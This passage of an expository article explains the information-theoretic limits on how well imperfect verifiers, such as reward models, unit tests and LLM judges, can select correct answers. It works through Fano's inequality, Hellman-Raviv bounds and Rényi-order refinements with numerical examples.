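# Information-theoretic limits of imperfect verifiers: how well a noisy check can choose among candidate answers

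## What does a verifier tell us about an answer, in bits?

An imperfect verifier is a check on proposed answers that is sometimes wrong. Examples include unit tests for computer programs, automatic graders for mathematics, language models prompted to act as judges, and reward models, which are neural networks trained to score the quality of a response. Developers of AI systems use verifiers to choose among several answers that a language model has written to the same problem. The verifier scores each answer, and a program submits the one with the best score. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and noisy signals, gives limits on how often that choice can be right.

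Suppose a model writes five solutions to a school mathematics problem and only one is correct. The checking program accepts two, the correct one and a wrong one whose mistake it misses. Only one solution can be submitted. The verdicts on these two are identical, so they give no reason to prefer either, and a program that picks between them at random will submit the correct solution half the time.

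Hou (2026) measured the same effect on a larger scale in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. A small open language model answered 512 grade-school problems 32 times each. About 21% of the answers were correct, and 77% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Hou then flipped 10% of an exact grader's verdicts at random and used the altered verdicts to choose one answer per problem. The chosen answer was correct on 53% of problems, compared with 77% using the exact grader. With half the verdicts flipped, the figure fell to 21%, no better than choosing an answer blindly.

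Common selection methods can also miss correct answers that are among the candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, a majority vote over one Llama model's answers stays near 43% correct, while the chance that at least one answer is correct reaches 98%.

### The verifier as a noisy channel

The generator produces answers, called candidates. Each candidate has a hidden true quality, Q. In the simplest case, Q is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier gives each candidate a score, S. A verdict (accept or reject) is a score with only two possible values. The selector is a rule that uses the scores, but not Q, to choose which candidate to submit. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar setup, in which reward models give scores anywhere between 0 and 1 and language-model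 judges give scores of exactly 0 or 1.

Three probabilities describe a generator and a verifier that accepts or rejects its candidate answers. The base rate, p, is the probability that a newly generated candidate is correct. The true positive rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and the false positive rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, but real verifiers can fall short on both. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can accept wrong programs because they miss edge cases, and that graders for mathematics often recognise only some of the valid answers.

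Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described a simple noisy channel by a table that gives, for each symbol sent, the probability of each symbol being received. A verifier can be described the same way, with Q as the input, S as the output, and the true and false positive rates determining the probabilities in the table. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, Good and Card had already taken a similar approach in medicine in 1971, when they introduced the idea of patient and doctor as an information channel.

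The comparison is limited because a telephone engineer can choose how to encode a message. Shannon proved that good encoding can make errors as rare as desired at any transmission rate below the channel's capacity. Nobody can encode Q this way, because a candidate is already correct or wrong when the verifier examines it. The selector has to work with the information that remains after the noise.

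How far a score should shift a belief about a candidate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is for a correct candidate than for a wrong one. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the rule for acceptance. It multiplies the odds of correctness, p/(1 − p), by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. (The rule assumes that, once correctness is fixed, the verifier's errors do not depend on the generator.) Turning the new odds back into a probability gives the precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

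precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

A verifier that returns a numerical score needs a threshold for accepting answers. Lowering the threshold accepts more correct candidates but also more wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect ordering. *UniScale* (2026) reports an area of 0.81 for one verifier, over 105,840 answers to 210 questions. Scores for correct answers averaged 0.88 and clustered near 1, while those for wrong answers were more spread out.

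### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures the uncertainty about Q before anyone has seen a score. For a quantity with two values, the definition that Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, give comes to

H(Q) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a candidate that is certain to be correct has an entropy of 0. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains entropy as average surprise. If one candidate in five is correct, learning that a candidate is correct carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of surprise, and learning that it is wrong carries 0.32 bits. The entropy is therefore 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits.

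Conditional entropy, H(Q|S), is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the score. To calculate it, work out the entropy of Q separately for each possible score, then average the results, weighting each score by how often it occurs. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty:

I(Q;S) = H(Q) − H(Q|S)

Shannon illustrated both quantities with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and noise that corrupts 1 digit in 100. The line delivers 919 bits of information a second, fewer than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the recipient cannot tell which digits are wrong. That uncertainty is the conditional entropy, and it equals 0.081 bits per digit. If the noise were so bad that the output was independent of the input, half the digits would still be right by chance, but the line would deliver no information.

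A verifier's accuracy is misleading for the same reason. At a base rate of 0.2, a verifier that rejects everything is correct on 80% of candidates, but its verdicts have zero mutual information with Q.

KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average log likelihood ratio between them, taken under the first:

D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/R(x))

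For example, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. The divergence between its verdicts on correct and wrong candidates is 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9) = 2.54 bits, which is the average evidence that a verdict on a correct candidate provides in that candidate's favour.

The order of the two distributions can greatly affect the divergence. Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate but rejects 10% of correct ones. The divergence taken under correct candidates is infinite, because a single acceptance proves that a candidate is correct. Taken under wrong candidates, it is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, because a rejection is strong evidence that a candidate is wrong but does not prove it.

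Mutual information is a KL divergence that compares the joint distribution of Q and S with the one they would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when the score is independent of quality.

### A worked example

Let the base rate be 0.2, the true positive rate 0.9 and the false positive rate 0.1. Out of 1,000 candidates, the expected numbers are:

| Verdict | Correct | Wrong | Total |
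|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Reject | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 26% of candidates, and its precision is 180/260 = 0.69. The odds rule gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 4 before the check become 9 to 4 after an acceptance, and 9/13 is 0.69. Precision is this low, even though the check is right nine times in ten, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones four to one. The tenth of them that the verifier accepts makes up 80 of the 260 acceptances.

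Before the verdict, H(Q) is 0.722 bits. An accepted candidate is correct with probability 0.692, which leaves 0.890 bits of uncertainty. A rejected one is correct with probability 20/740 = 0.027, which leaves 0.179 bits. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

H(Q|S) = 0.26 × 0.890 + 0.74 × 0.179 = 0.364 bits

I(Q;S) = 0.722 − 0.364 = 0.358 bits

One verdict therefore removes about half of the uncertainty. (That the two results both round to 0.36 is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

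An acceptance makes the selector less certain about the candidate, raising the entropy from 0.722 to 0.890 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu stress that an observation lowers entropy on average, but a particular outcome can raise it. Here, the candidate was probably wrong before the check and is probably correct after an acceptance, but with less confidence. The acceptance is still informative. Benish measures the information in a single test result by the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old, which is 0.82 bits for an acceptance and 0.20 bits for a rejection. The average over the two verdicts is again 0.358 bits.

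The mutual information depends on the generator as well as the verifier. At a base rate of 0.5, the same verifier would provide 0.53 bits per verdict, the most that a yes/no check with 10% of its verdicts flipped can provide. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) derives this maximum as 1 − h(ε), where ε is the flip rate and h(ε) is the entropy of a two-way split with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. At a base rate of 0.01, the verifier would provide only 0.025 bits per verdict, and eleven of every twelve accepted candidates would be wrong.

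### What processing can do to a score

Selectors often transform scores before using them, for instance by rounding them or by applying a threshold. The data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. If T is any quantity calculated from S alone, with or without added randomness, then

I(Q;T) ≤ I(Q;S)

Anyone who has S can produce T without looking at the candidate again, so S and T together contain exactly as much information about Q as S alone. T alone cannot contain more information about Q than the pair, so it cannot contain more than S.

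Processing that can be undone, such as doubling every score, loses no information, but other processing can lose a lot. Benish gives the example of a medical test for a disease with a base rate of 0.2, where the results of healthy and diseased people follow bell curves of equal width centred one standard deviation apart. The full numerical result provides 0.106 bits about the disease on average. Reducing it to positive or negative loses about a third of that, leaving 0.071 bits, even at the cutoff that preserves the most information. Data from exercise electrocardiograms, used to diagnose heart disease, show a similar loss when six categories of result are merged into two.

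*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) applies the inequality to evaluating AI systems when no answer key exists. It scores outputs with measures of shared information, so that attempts to game the score after the fact degrade the information in the output.

The inequality covers only operations on S. It does not apply to a second check that examines the candidate itself, because that check may bring in new evidence.

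### Judging one candidate and picking from a pool

Judging means deciding whether a given candidate is correct. The natural measure is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any rule can reach when guessing a hidden variable from the evidence. In the worked example, the best rule is to believe the verdict. This rule errs on the 80 wrong candidates the verifier accepts and the 20 correct ones it rejects, so the Bayes error is 0.10. Without the verdict, the best rule would be to call every candidate wrong, with an error of 0.20. Calmon, Varia and colleagues (2013), in *Bounds on inference*, study lower bounds on this kind of error. Fano's inequality, which is based on conditional entropy, is central among these bounds.

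Picking means submitting one candidate from a pool. The measure of success is selection accuracy, the probability that the submitted candidate is correct. It can never exceed coverage, the probability that the pool contains a correct candidate. A common method, best-of-N, is to draw N candidates and submit the one the verifier scores highest. This works even if the verifier wrongly rejects most of the correct candidates, provided that a correct one still gets the highest score.

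A test that doesn't make judgments of individual candidates more accurate can still help choose among them. With the cutoff in place, the medical test from Benish has a true positive rate of 0.63 and a false positive rate of 0.25. Applied to candidates with a base rate of 0.2, those rates give a precision of 0.39. An accepted candidate is still more likely wrong than correct, so the most accurate rule is to call every candidate wrong whatever the verdict, and the Bayes error stays at 0.20. But submitting an accepted candidate instead of a random one raises the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.39.

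A judge answers a yes/no question, which involves at most 1 bit. A selector picks one of N candidates, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that this choice can convey up to log₂ N bits, or 5 bits for a pool of 32. The paper also cautions that this bound does not limit how much selection can improve the answer, since a single bit is enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one. For large pools, the limit on selection accuracy depends on which candidates reach the top of the ranking, so it does not follow from the Bayes error.

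Experimenters also need separate measurements. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports the area under the ROC curve alongside best-of-N accuracy, and treats accuracy as the primary measure of selection. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selectors only on problems whose samples include both a correct and a wrong answer, because every selector gets the same result on the others. Pooling candidates from different problems can also overstate how well a verifier selects. On a set of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar found an area under the curve of 0.79 when comparing candidates across all tasks, but 0.75 when comparing candidates for the same task, which is the only comparison that affects selection.

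Hou's experiment shows how much results on the two tasks can differ. Its noisy grader had the same error rates as in the worked example, and the base rate was almost the same, at 0.209. The formula for precision then predicts that 70% of all accepted answers are correct, but only 53% of the submitted answers were. The figures differ because the problems varied in difficulty. Easy problems contribute many correct accepted answers, which raises the precision, but each problem counts only once when the system submits a single answer per problem. For 23% of the problems, none of the 32 answers was correct, so any answer the grader accepted was wrong.

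## How does missing information set a minimum error rate?

Fano's inequality converts the conditional entropy, H(Q|S), into a minimum error rate for decisions based on a verifier's score. This minimum applies to every possible rule for using the score.

Robert Fano derived the inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a doctoral seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it first circulated in class notes. Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, date the inequality to 1952 and its formal publication to Fano's 1961 textbook.

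Information theorists mostly use Fano's inequality to prove that no code can send messages reliably at rates above a channel's capacity. *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (2026) extends it to single sequences with no probability model, replacing conditional entropy with the number of bits needed to compress one sequence given the other.

### The inequality and its proof

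Let X be a hidden variable with M possible values, and let Y be the evidence about it. Someone guesses X from Y, and Pe is the probability that the guess is wrong. Fano's inequality is

H(X|Y) ≤ h(Pe) + Pe log₂(M − 1)

where h(Pe) is, as before, the entropy of a two-way split with probabilities Pe and 1 − Pe. The right-hand side grows with Pe until Pe reaches 1 − 1/M, the error rate of a blind guess among M equally likely values. A large conditional entropy therefore forces the error rate up.

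Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the formula by counting the bits needed to resolve the uncertainty in two stages. Learning whether the guess is right takes at most h(Pe) bits. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction Pe of the time, M − 1 values remain, and identifying the true one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits.

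The proof makes this argument exact using two facts about entropy. The first is the chain rule, under which the uncertainty about a pair of variables equals the uncertainty about one plus the uncertainty about the other once the first is known. The second is that a variable with K possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ K. *Fano's Inequality*, a set of lecture slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, proves the second fact by showing that log₂ K minus the entropy equals the KL divergence between the variable's distribution and the uniform one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

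Let the error indicator E be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. The argument, which *Quantum information theory* gives in much the same form, then has four steps.

1. Apply the chain rule to the pair (E, X) in both orders. This gives H(X|Y) + H(E|X,Y) = H(E|Y) + H(X|E,Y).
2. The term H(E|X,Y) is zero. Y determines the guess, and comparing the guess with X shows whether it is wrong. Hence H(X|Y) = H(E|Y) + H(X|E,Y).
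3. Evidence cannot raise entropy on average, so H(E|Y) is at most H(E), which equals h(Pe).
4. If E is 0, X equals the guess and no uncertainty remains. If E is 1, X is one of the other M − 1 values, with an entropy of at most log₂(M − 1). Since E is 1 with probability Pe, H(X|E,Y) is at most Pe log₂(M − 1).

Adding the limits from steps 3 and 4 gives the inequality. It also holds for a guesser who tosses coins, because the tosses carry no information about X and can count as part of Y without changing H(X|Y).

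Only steps 3 and 4 can loosen the bound. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses the inequality to relate a model's error rate to the information in its output, and calculates separately how much each step loosens the bound when all values of X are equally likely. Step 3 is exact if the error rate is the same for every value of the evidence. Step 4 is exact if, whenever the guess is wrong, all the other values are equally likely. When both conditions hold, the inequality becomes an equality.

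Fano's inequality can hold with equality at every error rate up to 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of possible values. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the inequality as an exact maximum, showing that h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1) is the largest conditional entropy compatible with an error rate of at most ε, where h is the binary entropy function. No bound that uses only the conditional entropy and M can be tighter than Fano's.

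An example from Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, shows the inequality at work with three values. The evidence Y also has three values, all equally likely, and the probabilities of X after each come from a 3 × 3 magic square:

| Evidence | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 8/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 7/15 |
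| Y = 2 | 1/15 | 5/15 | 9/15 | 6/15 |
| Y = 3 | 6/15 | 7/15 | 2/15 | 8/15 |

The conditional entropy is 1.37 bits, so by Fano's inequality the error rate must be at least 0.40. The best possible guesses have an error rate of 7/15, or about 0.47. The bound is lower than this actual minimum because the error rate varies with the evidence and because the values that remain after a wrong guess are not equally likely.

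### One answer, correct or wrong

When a verifier judges a single candidate, the hidden variable is Q, which has two values. The last term of the inequality vanishes, because log₂(2 − 1) is zero. Knowing that a yes/no guess is wrong reveals the right answer. What remains is

H(Q|S) ≤ h(Pe)

In the worked example (base rate 0.2, verifier right nine times in ten), H(Q|S) is 0.364 bits. An error rate of 0.07 has an entropy of about 0.364 bits, so no rule for using the verdict can be wrong less than 7% of the time. The Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve, is 0.10, and h(0.10) is 0.469 bits. The difference of 0.105 bits comes entirely from step 3 of the proof, which uses a single error rate for both verdicts even though the best guess is wrong 31% of the time after an acceptance and only 3% of the time after a rejection.

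Textbooks often give a simpler version of the inequality that avoids solving for Pe inside h. It replaces h(Pe) by its maximum of 1 and M − 1 by M:

Pe ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ M

When M is large, the simple form lowers the minimum error rate only slightly. With 1,024 possible values and 3 bits of remaining uncertainty, it gives a minimum of 0.20, while the full inequality gives 0.22. With three values the difference is large, and in the magic-square example the minimum drops from 0.40 to 0.23.

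With two values, the simple form is useless. The entropy of a yes/no variable is never more than 1 bit, so the right-hand side is never above zero. For the worked example it is −0.64, and even a verifier that provides no information gets a minimum error of zero or less. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this case and recommend keeping the full inequality. When correct and wrong candidates are equally common, it gives

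Pe ≥ h⁻¹(1 − I(Q;S))

where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h on error rates between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that provides half a bit per verdict at that base rate therefore leaves an error of at least 0.11.

The inequality also limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate. *F³* (2026), a study of training experience for world-action models, applies it to a verifier that judges recorded clips against a set of goals. A verifier with a small error rate δ on a yes/no goal leaves at most h(δ) bits of uncertainty about whether the clip meets the goal. The paper notes that this guarantee is informative only for small δ. The function h rises very steeply near zero, so an error rate of 11% already allows half a bit of uncertainty, which is half the maximum for a yes/no goal.

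### How high the error can be

Fano's inequality gives a floor. A ceiling also exists, provided that the guesser uses the evidence as well as possible. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that the Bayes error satisfies

Pe ≤ H(X|Y) / 2

with the entropy in bits. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi had shown that the error is at most H(X|Y), and their result halved that limit.

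The proof for two values is short. Suppose a candidate with a given score is correct with probability q. The best guess is then wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller, and the remaining entropy is h(q). The curve h(q) rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at q = 1. Because it is concave, it is never below the straight lines joining those three points. The height of those lines at q is twice the error probability of the best guess. The error probability for each score is therefore at most half the remaining entropy, and averaging over all scores gives the bound.

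Hellman and Raviv extended the bound to any number of values by induction. They merged the most probable value with another, applied the bound to the shorter list, and added the entropy needed to tell the merged pair apart.

For more than two values, H(X|Y)/2 is not the best possible ceiling. If k equally likely values remain, the entropy is log₂ k and the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. Plotting error against entropy for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a series of points: an error of 0 at 0 bits, 1/2 at 1 bit, 2/3 at 1.58 bits, 3/4 at 2 bits. The best ceiling joins neighbouring points with straight lines. When H(X|Y) lies between log₂ k and log₂(k + 1), it is

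Pe ≤ (k − 1)/k + (H(X|Y) − log₂ k) / (k(k + 1) log₂((k + 1)/k))

For k = 1, this reduces to H(X|Y)/2. In the magic-square example, k is 2 and the ceiling is 0.61, while halving the entropy gives 0.69.

The corner points arise because, for a given probability of the best guess, the entropy is lowest when the remaining probability is concentrated on as few values as possible. The straight lines arise because the error and the entropy are both averages over the evidence, and different pieces of evidence can leave different numbers of values possible.

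Several people found these ceilings independently, and Hu and Xing report that researchers disagree about who was first. Kovalevskij published the piecewise-linear form in 1965, in work on character recognition. Chu and Chueh published another upper bound in 1966, and Tebbe and Dwyer derived the piecewise-linear bound in 1968. In *Relations between entropy and error probability* (1994), Feder and Merhav put the ceiling and Fano's floor together and showed that both are sharp, meaning that some distributions reach them.

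A smoother but looser version is Pe ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(X|Y)), which touches the piecewise-linear upper bound only at its corners. Prasad (2014), in *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds*, found this kind of bound rather loose for a detector that had to locate a point source of light and identify its spectrum at the same time. Prasad tightened both the lower and upper bounds by also using the probability of the second most likely value, then the third, and so on. This refinement doesn't help with a yes/no question, because the probability of one value determines the probability of the other.

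Fano's lower bound on the error rate holds for every decision rule, but the upper bounds hold only for the best one. In the worked example, someone who calls accepted candidates wrong and rejected ones correct will be wrong 90% of the time. The entropy is still 0.364 bits, because swapping the labels on the verdicts loses no information.

Hellman and Raviv also considered a judge who abstains whenever the best guess has a probability below some threshold t. The chance that the judge decides and is wrong is then at most H(Q|S) × (1 − t)/h(1 − t). With t = 0.7 in the worked example, the judge abstains on every accepted candidate, because an accepted candidate is only 69% likely to be correct. The bound on errors is 12%, and the actual rate is 2%, the share of candidates that are correct but rejected. Hellman and Raviv also showed that the judge's abstention rate is at most the ordinary Bayes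 error divided by 1 − t. Here that bound is 33%, and the actual rate is 26%.

### Which verifiers reach the limits

In the worked example, the floor and ceiling confine the Bayes error to between 0.07 and 0.18. The true value is 0.10, but the entropy alone does not narrow the range further, because other verifiers with the same conditional entropy have different error rates. The table compares four of them at a base rate of 0.2, using expected counts for 1,000 candidates. All four leave about 0.364 bits of uncertainty and so provide about 0.358 bits of information per verdict.

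| Verifier | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable after either verdict | 141 | 11 | 59 | 789 | 70 |
| Never accepts a wrong candidate | 126 | 0 | 74 | 800 | 74 |
| Worked example | 180 | 80 | 20 | 720 | 100 |
| Never rejects a correct candidate | 200 | 166 | 0 | 634 | 166 |

A verifier reaches Fano's minimum error rate when its accept and reject verdicts are equally likely to be right. In the top row of the table, 7% of accepted candidates are wrong and 7% of rejected ones are correct. At a base rate of 0.2, this requires a much lower error rate on wrong candidates than on correct ones, with a false positive rate of 0.013 and a true positive rate of 0.71. Equal error rates on correct and wrong candidates, as in the worked example, make the two verdicts equally reliable only when the base rate is 0.5.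 At that base rate, the worked example's verifier leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether a candidate is correct, and its error rate of 0.10 is exactly Fano's minimum.

A useless verifier can also reach Fano's lower bound on error. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) gives the example of a classifier that assigns everything to the larger class. At a base rate of 0.2, a verifier that rejects everything does this. Its error rate is 0.20, and it removes none of the original uncertainty, which is h(0.20) = 0.722 bits. Reaching the bound therefore means only that the error is as low as the remaining uncertainty permits, not that the verifier is good.

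A verifier reaches the ceiling when each score either shows for certain whether a candidate is correct or leaves a 50% chance that it is. For example, a verifier might score each candidate as certainly correct, certainly wrong or unsure. Out of 1,000 candidates, it marks 18 as certainly correct and 618 as certainly wrong, and these two labels are always right. The other 364 are marked unsure, and half of them are correct. The entropy is 0.364 bits, because 36.4% of candidates have 1 bit of uncertainty each and the rest have none. The best rule is wrong on half of the unsure candidates, which gives 182 errors.

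A verifier that only accepts or rejects has less freedom. At a known base rate, it usually cannot reach the ceiling of H(Q|S)/2, and Hu and Xing's analysis gives a lower one. For a base rate p of at most 0.5, the highest possible Bayes error is the value of Pe that solves

(p + Pe) × h(p / (p + Pe)) = H(Q|S)

unless that value exceeds p, in which case the highest error is p. The formula describes a verifier that accepts every correct candidate together with some wrong ones. The accepted share is p + Pe, and all the uncertainty lies there. With p = 0.2 and 0.364 bits, the solution is 0.166, which is the bottom row of the table. Knowing the base rate and the type of score thus narrows the range from 0.07–0.18 to 0.07–0.17.

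Sason and Verdú give a yes/no case in which the error does reach H/2. The verifier has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.2, the false positive rate is 0.25, so the verifier accepts 200 correct candidates and 200 wrong ones out of every 1,000. Its verdicts reduce the uncertainty from 0.722 to 0.400 bits, yet the Bayes error is 0.20, the same as with no verifier. The verdicts provide 0.322 bits of information, only slightly less than the 0.358 bits from the verifier in the worked example, which halves the error.

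The ratio of the error ceiling to the error floor grows as verifiers improve. At a conditional entropy of 0.364 bits, the ceiling is 2.6 times the floor. At 0.01 bits, the error rate can be anywhere from 0.0009 to 0.005, a ratio of almost 6, and the ratio grows without limit as the conditional entropy approaches zero. A very low conditional entropy guarantees a low error rate, but it is a poor guide to which of two excellent verifiers makes fewer mistakes.

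### Where the average loses the error rate

The same H(Q|S) can correspond to a range of error rates because it is an average over scores. For a yes/no question, the entropy after a particular score determines the error rate of the best guess, because each entropy between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one error rate between 0 and 0.5.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting emotion labels on which human annotators disagree. It applies Fano's inequality to each item and averages the resulting minimum error rates. This always gives a bound at least as tight as applying the inequality once to the average entropy. For yes/no labels, the item-by-item bound equals the Bayes error exactly.

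The same calculation works for the verifier in the worked example. An acceptance leaves 0.890 bits, which corresponds to an error of 0.308. A rejection leaves 0.179 bits, which corresponds to an error of 0.027. Weighting by how often each verdict occurs gives

0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.10

which is the true Bayes error. Applying the inequality after averaging gave only 0.07. The item-by-item method has a cost, however. It requires the probability of correctness after each separate score, and anyone who has those probabilities can work out the Bayes error directly, without any entropy.

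### Entropies of higher order

Another way to narrow the range is to change the measure of uncertainty. Shannon's entropy is one member of a family that Rényi introduced, indexed by a number α called the order. Rényi's formula covers a single distribution, and extending it to conditional entropy takes some care. Simply averaging the Rényi entropy over the evidence can make the uncertainty appear to rise after an observation. The Japanese information theorist Suguru Arimoto proposed a definition that avoids this problem, and Sason and Verdú use it:

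H_α(X|Y) = (α/(1 − α)) log₂ N_α

For each piece of evidence, we take the probabilities of the possible values of X given that evidence, raise each to the power α, add them up, and take the α-th root of the sum. N_α is the average of these roots over all the evidence. As α approaches 1, H_α(X|Y) becomes the ordinary conditional entropy.

Raising probabilities to a high power makes the small ones negligible next to the largest. As α grows, N_α therefore depends more and more on the probability of the best guess alone. In the limit of infinite order, N_α is the average probability that the best guess is right, and the entropy gives the Bayes error exactly:

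Pe = 1 − 2^(−H_∞(X|Y))

In the worked example, the best guess is right with probability 0.692 after an acceptance and 0.973 after a rejection. The average, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, is 0.90, so H_∞ is 0.152 bits and the minimum error rate is 0.10.

Sason and Verdú prove a generalisation of Fano's inequality for every positive order, along with a matching generalisation of the piecewise-linear ceiling. For a yes/no question with α above 1 and an error of at most 0.5, the two combine into

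((1 − Pe)^α + Pe^α)^(1/α) ≤ N_α ≤ 1 − (2 − 2^(1/α)) Pe

The left-hand inequality gives the minimum error and the right-hand one gives the maximum. For order 2 in the worked example, N₂ is 0.758 after an acceptance and 0.973 after a rejection, and 0.917 on average. The two inequalities then put the error between 0.087 and 0.141. The same calculation for other orders gives the following ranges.

| Order α | Conditional entropy (bits) | Minimum error | Maximum error |
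|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.364 | 0.070 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.098 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| Infinite | 0.152 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The bounds are also tighter at higher orders in the magic-square example, where the true error is 0.467. Shannon entropy gives bounds of 0.40 and 0.61, order 10 gives 0.464 and 0.499, and order 100 gives 0.467 and 0.470. Sason and Verdú caution, with a two-value example, that the bounds do not always tighten steadily as the order rises.

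Higher orders have a second advantage when errors are rare. As the error rate shrinks, the ratio of the ceiling to the floor grows without limit for Shannon entropy but stays bounded for any order above 1. For order 2, the largest entropy compatible with a very small error rate is only about 1.7 times the smallest.

The entropy of infinite order is the Bayes error on a different scale, so estimating it still requires knowing how likely the best guess is to be right after each score. The higher orders also lack the chain rule used in the usual proof of Fano's inequality, so Sason and Verdú had to prove their version another way. Shannon entropy has the chain rule, so one can add up the information from several pieces of evidence even when the error rate can't be calculated.

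## How much information does it take to find the one correct answer among many?

Fano's inequality also applies when a selector picks one candidate from a pool. In the simplest case, exactly one of N candidates is correct, and its position, J, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to N. The selector uses all N scores to choose a position, and succeeds only if that position is J. This task is the same as decoding a message with N possible values, though real pools can contain several correct candidates or none.

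### Fano's inequality for the position

Before any scores arrive, the uncertainty about J is log₂ N bits, which is 4 bits for 16 candidates and 10 bits for 1,024. Let S now stand for the whole list of scores. The uncertainty that remains is log₂ N − I(J;S), and the simple form of Fano's inequality becomes

accuracy ≤ (I(J;S) + 1) / log₂ N

Scarlett (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* that the information learned has to come close to the prior uncertainty. Finding the correct answer among N candidates with accuracy a requires at least a × log₂ N − 1 bits. For 90% accuracy, that is 2.6 bits with 16 candidates, 8 bits with 1,024 and about 17 bits with a million. At that accuracy, each doubling of the pool adds 0.9 bits.

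A list of 1,024 verdicts could in principle carry 1,024 bits, but very little of that would be about J. Let P₁ be the distribution of scores for correct candidates and P₀ the distribution for wrong ones, and suppose that the scores are independent once J is fixed. Then

I(J;S) ≤ D(P₁‖P₀)

whatever the size of the pool. The proof uses a general bound that Scarlett and Cevher give for mutual information.

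1. For each position j, take the KL divergence between the distribution of the score list when candidate j is correct and the overall distribution of the list. The average of these divergences over all positions is I(J;S).
2. Replacing the overall distribution with any other reference distribution cannot lower this average. The amount it adds is itself a KL divergence, which is never negative.
3. Choose as the reference a pool in which every candidate is wrong. The scores of the other N − 1 candidates then have the same distribution on both sides and cancel. Only candidate j's score is left, and it contributes D(P₁‖P₀).

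The position of the correct candidate affects the list of scores in only one place, so a larger pool supplies no more than this fixed amount of information. Combining the two inequalities gives

accuracy ≤ (D(P₁‖P₀) + 1) / log₂ N

For any verifier with a finite divergence, this cap falls towards zero as the pool grows.

How well the scores identify J also depends on whether the verifier's errors are independent across candidates. Suppose half of the variance in its scores comes from an error shared by every candidate for the same problem, perhaps because the verifier scores answers on that topic too high. Comparing candidates cancels the shared error, so the scores identify J better than the divergence for a single candidate suggests.

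### Verdicts that are right nine times in ten

The verifier from the worked example accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and its divergence is 2.54 bits. The exact accuracy is also easy to calculate. The best rule is to submit an accepted candidate, chosen at random if there are several, and to guess blindly if there are none. This gives

accuracy = TPR × (1 − (1 − FPR)^N) / (N × FPR) + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)^(N − 1) / N

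The first term is the chance that the verifier accepts the correct candidate and that candidate is then chosen at random. The second is the chance that the verifier rejects everything and the blind guess is right.

| Candidates | Cap from Fano's inequality | Exact accuracy | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.063 |
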